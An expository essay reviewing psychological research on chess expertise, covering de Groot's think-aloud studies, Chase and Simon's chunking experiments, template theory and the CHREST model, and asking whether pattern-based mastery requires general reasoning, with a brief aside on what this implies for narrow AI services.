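# Chunking and Pattern Recognition in Human Experts, and Whether Mastery Needs General Reasoning

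## What chess masters do differently, and the question it raises

Experts in many fields choose well within seconds and often cannot explain how. The leading explanation in psychology is that they recognise the situation. Long practice has stored many patterns in their memory, and a new case that resembles an old one reminds them what to do. Much of the early evidence comes from chess. In the 1890s Alfred Binet, the French pioneer of intelligence testing, studied masters who could play without seeing the board. He expected to find exceptional visual memories but concluded that they could do this only because they knew the game so well.

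The modern research starts with Adriaan de Groot, a Dutch psychologist who was also an international chess player. *Thought and Choice in Chess* (de Groot, 1978), the English edition of his 1946 thesis, describes how he showed players unfamiliar positions from real games and asked them to think aloud while choosing a move. Six of his subjects were grandmasters, the highest rank of tournament player, and two of these, Alexander Alekhine and Max Euwe, were world champions. The rest ranged from masters to ordinary club players. He had no tape recorder, and he wrote down some of the sessions on the ship that carried the players to a tournament in Buenos Aires in 1939.

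He expected the masters to play better and to calculate deeper. They did play better.

The most telling comparison comes from a single position, which he labelled A. White has 56 legal moves there, and the best is to take a knight in the middle of the board with a bishop, which wins by force. Black can recapture in three ways. Two lose material at once, and the third leaves a black knight stuck and White clearly better. Psychologists use the term search, or look-ahead, for working out consequences step by step like this. A half-move is one move by one side, so "Bishop takes knight, pawn takes bishop, queen comes out" is a line of three half-moves.

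Five grandmasters tried position A, and so did five players of the rank called expert, one class below master. These are the averages:

| | Grandmasters | Expert-class players |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes to decide | 9.6 | 12.8 |
| Different first moves considered | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| All moves mentioned, for both sides | 35.0 | 30.8 |
| Deepest line, in half-moves | 6.8 | 6.6 |
| Quality of the chosen move (10 = won, 5 = even) | over 8 | 5.2 |

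Only the last row shows a large difference between the groups. Four of the five grandmasters would almost certainly have won from the position, while all five expert-class players missed the chance. Alekhine never looked more than five half-moves ahead, whereas one expert-class player thought for 22 minutes and looked ten half-moves ahead but still missed the win.

De Groot thought most of the weaker players missed the winning move because they never seriously considered it, since it gives up a strong attacking bishop for a knight. "Keep your attacking bishop" is a heuristic, a rule of thumb that is useful but sometimes fails. It fails in Position A, and the grandmasters saw that quickly.

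This result shows that strong and very strong players can differ greatly in the moves they choose while hardly differing in how much they search. It does not show that grandmasters cannot out-calculate other people, since it comes from only ten players and one position. The grandmasters may also not have been trying their hardest. De Groot admits that they would not or could not concentrate on somebody else's position for more than five to ten minutes, and Alekhine hinted that he would have taken more trouble in a real game. Position A also did not demand deep calculation from anyone who spotted the right first move. *Expertise in Chess* (Gobet and Charness, 2006) adds that later studies with weaker players in the sample did find some differences in search.

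### The first few seconds

If the amount of search does not explain the gap, something before the search might. In a few sessions, de Groot stopped the player after ten or fifteen seconds and asked for a report. After ten seconds with a difficult endgame, Euwe knew the rough material balance and that his two bishops gave him some compensation for being behind. He had also seen that his main task was to bring his rook into play, had two ways of doing it in mind, and already leaned towards the first move he later chose. De Groot judged that Euwe understood the position better than four other players, one of them a master, did after ten minutes or more. Gobet's *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess* slightly exaggerates the contrast, giving five seconds for Euwe and fifteen minutes for a strong amateur.

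In 1944 de Groot tested these first seconds separately. A fellow master picked positions from obscure games, and four players looked at each one, usually for two to ten seconds, then tried to reproduce it. Euwe and de Groot, who took the test himself as the master, each scored 93 per cent over fourteen positions. A former champion of Utrecht scored 68 per cent and a weaker club player 51, although both got a longer look at some of the positions. One player per level is weak evidence, but Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, found the same ordering with three other players and based a theory of chunks on it. A chunk is a familiar group of elements that memory stores as one unit.

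The result is surprising because short-term memory holds only a few items for some seconds, such as a door code between reading it and typing it in. One of the positions had 22 pieces, each on its own square. That is far too many separate items for anyone's short-term memory, yet Euwe got every one right after five seconds. He must have been drawing on something already in his long-term memory, which is very large and can keep a childhood address for sixty years. A master who sees a castled king with its rook beside it and three pawns in front can remember all five pieces as one arrangement that he has met thousands of times.

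This is recognition, in which a person matches the present situation to a stored pattern and the knowledge linked to that pattern comes to mind within seconds. That knowledge matters more than the recall itself. In that same five-second trial, Euwe's only task was to look at the position and remember it, yet he also remarked that taking a certain knight with his rook, which was the only winning move, deserved consideration.

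### How large the search problem is

A chess position has about 35 legal moves on average, so there are about 1.8 billion (35⁶) possible sequences of three moves by each side. De Groot, counting by hand through published games, found an average of 32.3, which gives 1.1 billion.

A player in a serious game has about three minutes per move. Gobet and Charness cite an estimate that moderately skilled players analyze about four moves a minute. At that speed, examining 1.8 billion moves would take nearly nine centuries. Grandmasters usually examine fewer than a hundred. On position A, Euwe mentioned 76 moves in all, the most of the five grandmasters, and Alekhine mentioned 20.

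Most of the 1.8 billion lines are not worth considering. When de Groot went through one of his own tournament games, he found no more than two good moves per position on average. But even a player who could instantly spot the four moves worth considering at every turn would face 4,096 lines after six turns. Spotting candidate moves is therefore not enough to get the number below a hundred. The player also has to know when to stop, which means judging an imagined position two or three moves ahead as good or bad without calculating further. De Groot pointed out that a master's quick perception works on every position he imagines along the way, as well as on the one in front of him. This makes recognition and search hard to separate, since much of what a player would call calculating consists of recognising things several moves deep.

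Players search the same few moves repeatedly. Across 46 sessions, they considered four or five different first moves on average and returned to moves they had already examined almost as many times, often searching deeper when they did.

Computers can rely more on search. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined hundreds of millions of positions per second. Programs that search this much can play well with fairly crude judgments of the position at the end of each line. Gobet and Charness conclude that knowledge and search can substitute for each other, and that humans rely heavily on knowledge because they search so slowly.

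### Why psychologists settled on chess

Gobet and Charness compare chess to the fruit fly, which geneticists use because it is convenient to study. The rules are simple enough for a five-year-old, but mastering the game takes years. Chess is unusual among skills because researchers can measure it so well.

They owe this mostly to the Elo rating, named after the physicist Arpad Elo and in use since the 1960s. It is a scale of playing strength on which the difference between two ratings predicts the expected score between the players, with a win counting as 1 and a draw as ½. If one player leads the other by *d* points, the usual formula is

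expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

A player with a lead of 200 rating points has an expected score of about 0.76 per game, or 76 points from a hundred games. A lead of 400 raises that to about 0.91. The expected score depends only on the difference in ratings, so a player rated 1700 should do as well against one rated 1500 as a player rated 2700 does against one rated 2500. Ratings rise when players score above expectation and fall when they score below it. Masters start at around 2200 and grandmasters at around 2500, and the best players in the world are rated above 2800.

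De Groot's subjects played before the rating scale existed, but the scale gives some idea of the gap he was trying to explain. In the United States, the expert class runs from 2000 to just under 2200. In a hundred games against an expert rated 2100, a grandmaster rated 2500 should score about 91 points. That is a very large difference in results compared with the difference between 6.8 and 6.6 half-moves.

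Chess players also write their games down, so a researcher can pick a real position that no subject has seen and know how the game continued. Positions A and B both came from de Groot's own games. Chess engines, programs that now play far better than any human, can grade the moves. De Groot had to judge moves by analysis, accepting one as better when he could demonstrate it convincingly to any unbiased strong player. Engines are more objective, but Gobet complained in the early 2000s that they caught mainly gross tactical mistakes, while top players more often lose through a build-up of small errors. Engines have improved a great deal since then.

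Elo ratings measure chess skill precisely, but nurses and fire commanders have no equivalent. Researchers who want to know whether one nurse or commander is better than another usually have to rely on years of service or colleagues' opinions, and neither is a very good guide. However, the rules of chess never change and both players see the whole board, so a finding about chess players may not carry over to people who work with changing conditions and incomplete information.

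### Three claims that are often run together

People who cite this research tend to move quickly from grandmasters' memories to large conclusions about the mind. They are usually relying on three separate claims:

1. Experts hold a vast pattern library, that is, a store of familiar patterns for one domain with actions and evaluations linked to them.
2. Recognition carries most of elite performance.
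3. Such mastery needs no general cognition to acquire or use, where general cognition means reasoning and learning abilities that work across unrelated domains, including ones the person has never practised.

De Groot's results mainly support the claim that masters have a library of patterns, though they reveal little about its size. It is less clear that the library is why masters win. An educated adult knows tens of thousands of words, but a large vocabulary is not what sets a great novelist apart from a competent one. Similarly, everyone near the top in chess might have the library, and careful calculation could decide who wins. Euwe's ten-second report is compatible with either explanation. He had the right plan almost at once, but then spent most of his analysis on a rival plan before rejecting it. Nobody can tell from one session whether he would have chosen as well without that check.

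Even if recognition accounts for most of elite play, mastery might still depend on general cognition, because players have to learn the patterns first. A player who spends the evening working out why she lost, or who decides that her defence is weak and finds a book about it, is using abilities that aren't specific to chess. The patterns she later recognizes may be a product of that reasoning. Chase and Simon describe skill in much this way, with fast perception replacing slow, deliberate reasoning over years of practice. If so, a grandmaster could play a whole game by recognition and still have needed a good general intellect to become a grandmaster.

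De Groot agreed with a group of Russian psychologists, who had tested masters in the 1920s, that a master's memory for chess comes from experience. But he thought it a "dangerous error" to treat that experience as ordinary routine that anyone could pick up. He saw a player's ability to build such a finely graded system from experience at all as the best proof of a special gift. He may or may not have been right about the gift, but he had noticed that explaining how experts use their patterns doesn't explain what it took to acquire them.

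The claim about general cognition is the one that matters for AI because, if it is true, machines could exceed humans at narrow tasks without being general reasoners. Much of what people want from advanced AI might then come from AI services, which each perform one bounded kind of task, rather than from agents pursuing broad goals of their own.

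## Chunks: what the memory experiments found

De Groot showed that strong chess players take in a position within seconds, but he could not measure the units they perceive. Chase and Simon found a way to measure them, and their experiments and the later corrections to them are still the main evidence that experts store a library of patterns in memory.

In *Expert Chess Memory*, Gobet and Simon (1998) define a chunk as a symbol in long-term memory that can have any number of parts and that a person retrieves in a single act of recognition. The word "banana" is one chunk for anyone who reads English, but a row of six shapes for anyone who doesn't know the alphabet. Whether chess pieces form a chunk therefore depends on the player as well as the board. Three neighbouring pieces are not a chunk for a player who has never stored that arrangement, while a queen and a rook far apart can be one for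 a player who knows them as a standard way of attacking a king.

A chunk is also different from a memory of a particular game. Chase and Simon's master recognised four of nine test positions within a second of seeing them. He put back 83 per cent of the pieces correctly in those four positions and 79 per cent in the other five, so knowing the game hardly helped him.

### Three players and two tasks

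The three players were a master, a strong amateur two classes below him (Class A) and a beginner. The positions came from published games between good players. Ten were from the middle game, with 24 to 26 pieces, and ten were endgames with 12 to 15. Chase and Simon made eight more by moving the pieces of real positions to random squares.

The memory task was much like de Groot's, with five seconds to look at each position. After any mistake the experimenters cleared the board and allowed another five seconds, until the player got everything right. These are the average numbers of pieces in the right place after the first look:

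| | Master | Class A player | Beginner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle-game positions | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| Endgame positions | 8 | 7 | 4 |

The master needed three or four looks to get a middle-game position perfect. The beginner once needed fourteen.

On the random boards the master's advantage disappeared. All three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions, and the task was so hard that nobody had to continue until the board was perfect. An unusually good memory for where things are should help on any board, so the master's advantage on real positions must come from something that random positions lack.

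Sixteen pieces is a low score compared with the 23 or 24 out of 25 that de Groot's masters managed. Chase and Simon blamed their choice of positions. Some came from games between weaker players, and some came from the middle of an exchange of pieces, where the master complained that he couldn't get the "sense" of what was going on. They tried again with nine positions from a book of puzzles, none of them from the middle of an exchange. This time the master got 81 per cent of the pieces right, the Class A player 49 and the beginner 33.

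### How a pause can mark the edge of a chunk

In the other task, the player copied a position that stayed in view on a second board, but he had to look away from his own board to see it. Chase and Simon assumed that a player picks up one chunk per glance, and they used videotape to time the placement of every piece. Pieces that a player put down without looking back seldom came more than two seconds apart. When the player looked back, the gap averaged about three seconds, from 2.8 for the master to 3.5 for the beginner.

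In the memory task, players can't glance back at the position because it has been removed, so glances can't show where one chunk ends and the next begins. But if a two-second gap separates chunks in copying, it might also do so in recall. Chase and Simon therefore counted pieces that followed each other within two seconds as one chunk, and treated any longer pause as a boundary.

To test this rule they looked at how the pieces were related. They recorded five relations between each piece and the next one placed: whether one attacks the other, whether one defends the other, whether they stand on adjacent squares, whether they have the same colour, and whether they are the same type of piece. If the pauses mark real boundaries, pieces placed in quick succession should have much more to do with each other than two pieces picked at random, while the pieces on either side of a long pause should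 look much like a random pair. The two extreme cases in the memory task came out like this:

| | Any two pieces on the board | Placed within 2 seconds | Placed after a longer pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the five relations | 32% | 3% | 26% |
| Defence, adjacency, colour and type together (nearly always pawns) | 1.6% | 18% | 2.6% |

The copying task gave almost the same pattern. Across all the combinations of relations, the frequencies within a glance correlated at 0.89 with the frequencies within two seconds in recall.

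This is good evidence that the pauses fall between groups of pieces, but weaker evidence that the groups come from years of study. The beginner's groups had the same kinds of relations as the master's, and similar groups turned up when the players copied random boards. Anybody might pick up a row of pawns together. In the memory task, the size of the groups did differ with skill. In middle-game positions, the first chunk averaged 3.8 pieces for the master, 2.6 for the Class A player and 2.4 for the beginner.

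The contents of the master's chunks also suggest chess knowledge. Of the 77 chunks he produced across 14 positions, 60 were of three familiar kinds: chains of pawns, castled kings with their defenders, and clusters of pieces of one colour, such as two rooks protecting each other. Chase and Simon picked out the 18 strongest attacks in these positions. In 11 of them, the master placed at least two of the attackers together, usually without their target. Such attackers often stand far apart and aim at the same region, so a person who grouped pieces only by nearness would miss them.

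One result went against the theory. If everyone's short-term memory holds the same small number of chunks, the master should have recalled bigger chunks than the weaker players, but not more of them. He recalled 7.7 chunks per middle-game position, compared with 5.7 for the Class A player and 5.3 for the beginner. Chase and Simon thought he might be linking chunks into something larger, or working out where pieces ought to be. The second possibility is a problem for any recall test. De Groot had calculated that a player could get 44 per cent of the pieces right just by setting up a typical position.

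### One master and the size of his hand

Psychologists have applied the theory to many kinds of expert, but it thus rested largely on one master. Gobet and Simon point out that he was in his mid-forties and out of practice. They also noticed that his use of real chess pieces could distort the results. A hand holds only a few pieces at once, so a player who remembered ten as one chunk would have to reach for more halfway through, and the delay could look like a boundary between chunks.

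They repeated both tasks with 26 players on a computer, where players placed each piece separately with a mouse, and subtracted the time spent moving the mouse to the square. The five masters recalled 92 per cent of the pieces in real positions, the nine expert-class players 57 per cent and the twelve Class A players 32 per cent. The results supported the two-second rule. In copying, about 80 per cent of the gaps within a glance were shorter than two seconds, compared with 1 per cent of the gaps between glances.

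The chunks, however, were far larger. In the recall task, the largest chunk in a position averaged nearly 17 pieces for masters, whereas the typical figure for the 1973 master was five. The troublesome difference in the number of chunks had mostly disappeared, with masters recalling less than one more than Class A players. Chunk size now accounted for nearly all of the masters' advantage.

Because both the players and the equipment had changed, Gobet and Clarkson (2004), in *Chunks in expert memory*, tested the same twelve people on a screen and with a real board. In recall, the four masters' largest chunk was 14.8 pieces on the screen and 7.5 on the board, although players recalled equally many pieces either way. The number of chunks rose from under three on the screen to 4.5 on the board. We would expect these results if reaching for pieces breaks up large chunks.

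The computer may instead overstate chunk size. Novices' largest chunk on the screen was 6.3 pieces, yet they placed only about four pieces per position correctly. The chunk count includes wrongly placed pieces, and a player can think of the next piece while still moving the mouse, so some of these "chunks" may be several small groups run together. Gobet and Simon answer that this would not affect masters more than other players. That isn't quite convincing, because masters place nearly three times as many pieces as novices and so have more to run together.

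Gobet and Clarkson also tried a method that doesn't depend on timing, asking their players to draw rings around the pieces that belonged together. The rings held 3.9 pieces on average in real positions, while the chunks from the copying task held 9.8. Masters drew rings no larger than anyone else's. The players had 28 boards to mark at the end of a long session, and many were losing interest. On two boards, one novice put all the white pieces in one ring and all the black pieces in another. Earlier researchers had more success with this method. Gobet and Simon cite a German study in which masters' groups averaged 3.6 pieces and those of weaker club players averaged 2.7.

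The size of a master's chunk therefore depends a great deal on how one measures it. Most of the evidence indicates that masters have larger chunks than weaker players, and that these can contain more than five pieces. Gobet and Simon believe that a master retrieves as many as fifteen pieces in a single act of recognition, but this is less certain. They take the largest chunks to be templates, which have a fixed core and open slots for the details of the position.

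### Random boards again

A master who knows thousands of patterns should occasionally find one on a random board by luck, just as a row of random letters sometimes contains a short word. Experts should therefore keep a small advantage when the material is random, although textbooks often report that they lose all of it.

Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, collected 13 experiments in which players saw random boards for ten seconds or less. The strongest group recalled more than the weakest in 12 of them. If skill made no difference, the strongest group would come out ahead in at least 12 of the 13 about once in 600 tries. The exception was the 1973 experiment, in which the master placed about two pieces and the beginner three. Most of the studies had too few players to detect a small effect, which is probably why the effect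 went unnoticed for so long.

Masters' advantage on random boards is small. Players rated 400 Elo points higher recall roughly one more piece on a random board, compared with about five more on a real one. Masters don't seem to get the extra piece by guessing, since they made no more wrong placements than weaker players in the experiments that recorded them. Gobet and Simon favour the explanation that random boards contain a few familiar patterns by chance, because a computer model that learned chunks from real games also improved slightly on random boards as it learned more. Masters may also know the empty board better, since they are quicker than novices at saying whether a square such as e4 is light or dark.

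### Patterns tied to places

The psychologist Dennis Holding, a critic of the chunking theory, proposed roughly that a chunk stores only how pieces relate to each other, for example "a bishop attacks a knight that a pawn protects". The same chunk would then work anywhere on the board and for either colour, so a master would need far fewer of them.

Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of random and distorted chess positions*, tested the idea with mirror images. Reflecting a position from left to right preserves every attack and defence, and leaves each side as well off as before except for the right to castle. But it moves every piece to a different file, so a king that castled on the usual side ends up on the less usual one. If chunks stored only relations, players should remember the reflected position as well as the original.

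They did not. Here is the percentage of pieces that 25 players recalled after five seconds:

| | Left and right as in the game | Left and right reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Masters | 77 | 63 |
| Expert-class players | 50 | 39 |
| Class A players | 35 | 28 |

Swapping White's and Black's arrangements made no reliable difference, so both columns include positions with the colours swapped. None of the players noticed the changes to the positions.

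Chunks could be tied to places even though recall drops by only ten points or so, because many patterns occur on both sides of the board in ordinary games and a player could have learned both versions separately. Gobet and Simon ran a program that stored every pattern together with its exact squares, and it lost 11.4 points on average, while the players lost 10.3. This similarity doesn't rule out some chunks that work anywhere, and Gobet and Simon allow that people may have both kinds.

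Experiments by the Finnish psychologist Pertti Saariluoma, which Gobet and Simon describe, support the same conclusion. He cut positions into quarters and swapped two of them, and players remembered the displaced quarters even less well than random boards. Players may have ignored the quarters that looked wrong, so he also built boards out of four quarters from four different games, each in its proper place. Players recalled these boards about as well as real positions. The boards had no overall plan, so a grasp of the whole position cannot be essential to recall.

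Location matters in play too. A knight on c3, near the middle of the board, controls eight squares, but on a3, at the edge, it controls only four. A pattern that left out the location would often suggest the wrong move.

Chess expertise seems to depend even on how the pieces look. Reingold and Sheridan (2023), in *Chess Expertise Reflects Domain-specific Perceptual Processing*, showed players six miniature boards, each with a king and two possible attackers, and asked them to find the board where both attackers were giving check. Experts were much faster than novices when the boards used the ordinary chess symbols. Their lead shrank substantially when letters replaced the symbols, although the problems were identical. The task requires hardly any memorising, so it is a useful check on the recall experiments.

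### Do experts exploit constraints instead?

In 1998 Kim Vicente and J. H. Wang offered a different explanation, the constraint attunement hypothesis. A constraint is a relationship in the material that matters to the expert's goals. In chess, for example, a king usually shelters behind pawns, and pieces tend to stand where they support an attack or a defence. Experts have learned to attend to such relationships, which give structure to what they see. The more of these relationships the material contains, the larger the experts' advantage can be. Fully random material contains none, so the advantage should disappear.

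This covers much more than chess. Vicente had earlier tested people on a simulated industrial plant, and experts remembered its final readings best when it had run normally, less well when it had a fault, and worst when the readings had changed in physically meaningless ways. He and Wang also objected, fairly, that some existing theories were based on people who had trained for years to memorise long strings of digits. Chess players don't train to memorise boards, so the recall task is "contrived" for them, and a theory has to explain why they are good at it anyway.

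Simon and Gobet (2000) reply in *Expertise Effects in Memory Recall* that players learn chunks in order to play and can then use them in whatever task a psychologist sets. They also object that the hypothesis does not describe how memory works. It gives no learning speeds and no limit on short-term memory, so by itself it cannot explain why masters recall a random board poorly after seeing it for five seconds but better after seeing it for longer. Since it has no general rule for identifying constraints, its defenders can choose them after seeing the results. Vicente (2000) answers these and other critics in the same journal, in *Revisiting the Constraint Attunement Hypothesis*.

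Vicente and Wang proposed an experiment that could separate the two accounts. An ordinary random board still has the set of pieces from a real game, which might count as a constraint. If the experimenter also picks the pieces at random, no constraint should remain, so the constraint hypothesis predicts that strong players will have no advantage. The chunking theory predicts a small advantage, because familiar patterns will still turn up by luck. Gobet and Waters ran the experiment with 36 players, from amateurs to grandmasters, and report in *The role of constraints in expert memory* that the stronger players still recalled more. They say the results fit the template version of the chunking theory and not the constraint hypothesis. A defender of the constraint hypothesis could say that some constraint remains, since no square can hold two pieces, but then it is hard to see what would count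 as random.

The two accounts agree on most other experiments and are partly compatible. The constraints of chess help explain why certain arrangements recur and are worth knowing, and chunks explain how a person could use them within five seconds.

### From remembering a position to choosing a move

The recall experiments show that masters have a library of chess patterns, but participants never have to find a good move. The patterns can explain good play only if recognising a chunk also brings a good move or plan to mind. Chase and Simon believed that it does, but counting correctly placed pieces does not test this.

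Holding doubted this, arguing that most of the chunks in the 1973 experiment consisted of pawns and that pawn formations don't suggest many moves. Gobet and Simon reply that pawn formations suggest a good deal, such as where a knight belongs, and that chess writers have written whole books about them. Holding also thought the chunks were too small to be informative. Gobet and Simon grant that this "may have some truth" for chunks of five or six pieces, which is one reason the dispute over chunk size matters.

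His strongest evidence comes from a 1982 experiment with Reynolds. They showed partly random positions to players rated from 1000 to 2200. The stronger players remembered these positions no better than the weaker ones but did better when they searched for the best move, so their advantage came from something other than memory for the position.

Gobet and Simon answer that players also recognise patterns in positions they imagine, as de Groot had pointed out, so familiar patterns may appear after a move or two even if the starting position is strange. They may well be right, but a recall test can't confirm or refute this, because it measures only what a player recognises on the board he is shown.

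They also argue that a chess player needs both the patterns and a highly selective search, and that it misreads the theory to treat recognition as nearly all of chess skill. Simon and Gobet report that their program CHREST recalls about 85 per cent of the pieces in a position, close to the 90 per cent of human masters. But a related program that links the same kind of patterns to moves, and does no search, plays weak chess.

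## How a large pattern library could be stored and used

A master who knew 50,000 chunks would need to find the right one almost at once. Comparing the board with each chunk in turn would be too slow, taking more than eight minutes even at a hundredth of a second per comparison. Psychologists have written computer programs that show how memory could search faster. Most of those that model chess memory descend from EPAM, which Edward Feigenbaum and Herbert Simon developed in the early 1960s to explain how people learn verbal material. A psychologist writing such a program has to specify quantities such as how long it takes to learn a chunk, and can then run the program on the same boards that people saw.

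### Sorting a position through a net

The core of EPAM is a discrimination net, a branching series of tests that leads from what a person sees to a chunk in long-term memory. Gobet (1998), in *Expert Memory*, gives ten milliseconds as the time for one test. If every test cut the remaining possibilities in half, sixteen tests would single out one chunk among 65,536 in about a sixth of a second. Real nets are less evenly balanced, but doubling the library still adds only about one more test, so a very large library can be fast to search.

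The net grows in two ways, and a castled king shows both. Suppose a beginner's net has only one entry for White's corner of the board, a king on g1. The beginner then sees a king on g1 behind pawns on f2, g2 and h2. The tests lead to the king entry, which is correct but incomplete, so the beginner adds to it, a process psychologists call familiarisation. After a few such positions, the entry holds the king and all three pawns, and later perhaps the knight that often stands on f3.

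In another game, White has pushed the last pawn to h3 to give the king an escape square. The tests lead to the same entry as before, but that entry doesn't match the board. The learner adds a branch with a test for a pawn on h3 and a new entry at the end. This process is called discrimination, and afterward the net leads to a different entry for each formation.

In *Five Seconds or Sixty?*, Gobet and Simon describe in detail CHREST, the most developed of the chess programs. Familiarisation takes about two seconds in CHREST, and discrimination takes about eight. The eight-second figure comes from older experiments on verbal learning, so nobody chose it to fit the chess results.

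A net like this can also misplace pieces, because an entry can hold more pieces than the tests check. A player might recognise the formation from the king and two pawns and then "remember" the third pawn on h2 when it was on h3. This is the main reason CHREST puts pieces on wrong squares.

None of this involves reasoning about chess. CHREST learns by scanning thousands of positions from masters' games, and its net contains no tests for threats or plans. This is limited evidence that a pattern library can be acquired without general cognition, because human masters had already produced the good positions and the program learns from them only how to remember a board. The learning process is also fairly general. Programs in the same family have modelled memory for digits and vocabulary learning, and Jessop, Pine and Gobet apply chunk learning to how people discover words in *Chunk-Based Incremental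 Processing and Learning*. So a narrow library might still be the product of a general ability to learn patterns.

### Where the figure of 50,000 comes from

In 1973 Simon and Kevin Gilmartin built MAPP, a program that used such a net to do the five-second recall task. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, MAPP picks a conspicuous piece and sorts that piece and its neighbours through the net. If they form a familiar chunk, the program puts a label for the chunk in short-term memory and moves to another piece. It stops when no conspicuous pieces remain or when it holds seven labels. To rebuild the position, it looks up each label and sets out the pieces.

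MAPP recalled more than Class A players but less than masters, and it tended to place the same groups of pieces as people did. Simon and Gilmartin extrapolated from its results that a net would need between 10,000 and 100,000 chunks to match the best players. Other writers usually give the figure as 50,000. Simon and Chase observed that a competent speaker of English knows a similar number of words.

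Nobody has counted the chunks in a master's memory. The extrapolation assumes that a master works as MAPP does, holding up to seven fairly small chunks at a time, but with a bigger net. It also assumes that recall keeps rising predictably as the net grows beyond the sizes Simon and Gilmartin tried.

Even if both assumptions are right, a recall score is a blunt instrument for measuring a library. In a simplified version of CHREST, Gobet and Simon found that recall rises with the logarithm of the number of chunks:

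percentage recalled = *a* + *b* × log(number of chunks).

The learner therefore has to multiply the size of the library by the same factor for each further gain of a few percentage points in recall. In the full program, increasing the library from 10,000 chunks to 300,000 raises recall after a one-second look only from about 44 to 55 per cent. A small error in measuring recall can cause a very large error in the estimated number of chunks, so it's better to remember the range than the figure of 50,000.

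Holding thought the estimated number of chunks was too high, and expected to halve it by using one chunk for both colours. But MAPP already stored identical white and black patterns as one chunk. He also expected to reduce the number by letting chunks apply anywhere on the board, but this conflicts with the results from mirrored boards.

Gobet and Simon conclude that 50,000 is not excessive. They refute Holding's arguments for a lower figure but give no independent reason to believe 50,000 is right.

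### Is there time to learn so many?

Chase and Simon thought that it takes at least ten years to become a master. Twenty hours a week for ten years is roughly 10,000 hours, which leaves 12 minutes for each of 50,000 chunks. The programs take eight seconds to create a chunk. At that speed, creating all 50,000 would take 111 hours, or less than three weeks of full-time work, and 300,000 would take under 700 hours.

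So a person could learn a library this large, but the calculation leaves most of the ten years unexplained. Part of the explanation is that eight seconds is the time it takes to store a pattern already in front of the player, who may have to wait months for it to turn up and may forget it afterwards. A chunk is also of little use in a game until the player has connected it to a move or a plan. Gobet points out that players also have to learn these connections, and no one has a good estimate of how long that takes.

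### What the first theory got wrong

In Chase and Simon's theory, a player who has looked at a board for five seconds holds a few labels in short-term memory. Five seconds is too short to store even one new chunk in long-term memory. If another task then fills short-term memory, the player should forget the position.

Chess players' recall of a position hardly suffers when they have to wait or do another task before reproducing it. In 1976 Neil Charness made players wait 30 seconds before they set up the position, and gave some of them another task during the wait. Their recall dropped by only 6 to 8 per cent. Even looking for the best move in a different position did little harm. In the same year, Peter Frey and Peter Adesman showed players two boards for eight seconds each and then made them count backwards aloud for up to half a minute. The players learned which board they had to reproduce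 only after they had finished counting, but they did nearly as well as players who had seen just one board.

Recalling several boards in a row is an even harder test of the theory. Seven chunks of four or five pieces come to about 30 pieces, hardly more than one full position. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Templates in chess memory*, showed players up to five positions for five seconds each. Players recalled a smaller percentage of the pieces as the number of boards rose, but strong players still remembered more pieces than the theory allows. One master practised until he could reproduce nine boards with over 70 per cent accuracy, placing as many as 160 pieces correctly. He used a memory technique that linked the positions to the names of famous players. Without such a technique, the limit for masters seems to be four or five boards.

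Larger chunks could save the theory, but only if a master has a library of far more than 100,000 chunks. If he recognises fifteen pieces at once, a single label covers most of a board, and he can keep one label for each board. But an exact arrangement of fifteen pieces rarely comes up twice, so he would need the larger library to have a good chance of recognising one.

Studies of people who memorise digits offered a solution. Chase and the psychologist Anders Ericsson had trained an otherwise unremarkable student to repeat long strings of digits, and trained memorisers eventually managed up to 100 digits at one per second. These memorisers could not have learned a separate chunk for every string they might hear. Chase and Ericsson proposed that the memorisers had built retrieval structures, frameworks in long-term memory with places ready for new items. Roman orators similarly memorised speeches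 by attaching the parts to a series of familiar locations.

### Templates

Gobet and Simon combined the two ideas in their template theory, in which a chunk that a player meets very often can develop into a template with open slots for new items.

One template that CHREST learned has a core of 13 pieces, seven white (including pawns on c4 and e4) and six black. A slot in the template can be for a square, such as g1, and hold whatever piece stands there, or for a type of piece, such as the white rook, and hold its square. In one test position, the program filled five slots: the white king on g1, a rook on e1, a bishop on f1, a black knight on d7 and a black pawn on b7. With these added to the core, a single label in short-term memory gave access to 18 pieces. Filling a slot takes a quarter of a second, so all five took little more than a second, whereas learning one new chunk would have taken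 eight seconds.

The program creates slots by itself, but only for chunks of at least five pieces. If more than three entries below such a chunk in the net involve the same square or the same type of piece, that feature evidently varies a lot, and the program turns it into a slot.

Templates can greatly reduce the number of patterns a player needs to store. Suppose five features of a familiar position can each take three values, giving 243 possible arrangements. A single template can replace the 243 separate chunks a player would otherwise need. The theory can therefore allow for large chunks without requiring an impossibly large library.

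It also explains the results that contradicted the first theory. A player who has to count backwards can keep one template in memory and recover most of the position from it afterwards, and a player who sees four boards needs to keep only one template for each. In *Pattern Recognition Makes Search Possible*, Gobet and Simon (1998) grant Holding's points that players store positions faster than the first theory allowed and that its chunks were too small, and they use templates to answer both.

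Most templates come from well-known openings, where the same set-up recurs. A player who recognises one can recall the name of the opening and the usual plans. Gobet and Simon expect Class A players to have few templates and masters to have several thousand. They once suggested that a template might take hours to learn. At two hours each, 3,000 templates would take 6,000 hours, which would account for much of the missing decade. But they wrote elsewhere that learning one takes "at least several minutes, possibly much more", so the estimate is too uncertain to show whether learning templates accounts for that time.

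### How closely CHREST matches people

To test the theory, Gobet and Simon showed 20 players positions for anything from one second to sixty, and ran CHREST under the same conditions. They described the results with the curve

*P* = 100 − *B*e^(−*c*(*t* − 1)),

where *P* is the percentage of pieces recalled after *t* seconds, *B* is the percentage still missing after one second, and *c* is the speed at which the player then fills the gap. These are the values for positions from real games:

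| | Recall after 1 second: players | Recall after 1 second: CHREST | Speed *c*: players | Speed *c*: CHREST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A (500 chunks in CHREST) | 25% | 30% | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Expert class (10,000 chunks) | 34% | 44% | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Masters (300,000 chunks) | 71% | 55% | 0.44 | 0.29 |

CHREST gets the order right and reproduces the masters' much faster improvement. But it captures only part of their advantage in the first second, when human masters are 46 points ahead of Class A players and the largest net is only 25 points ahead of the smallest.

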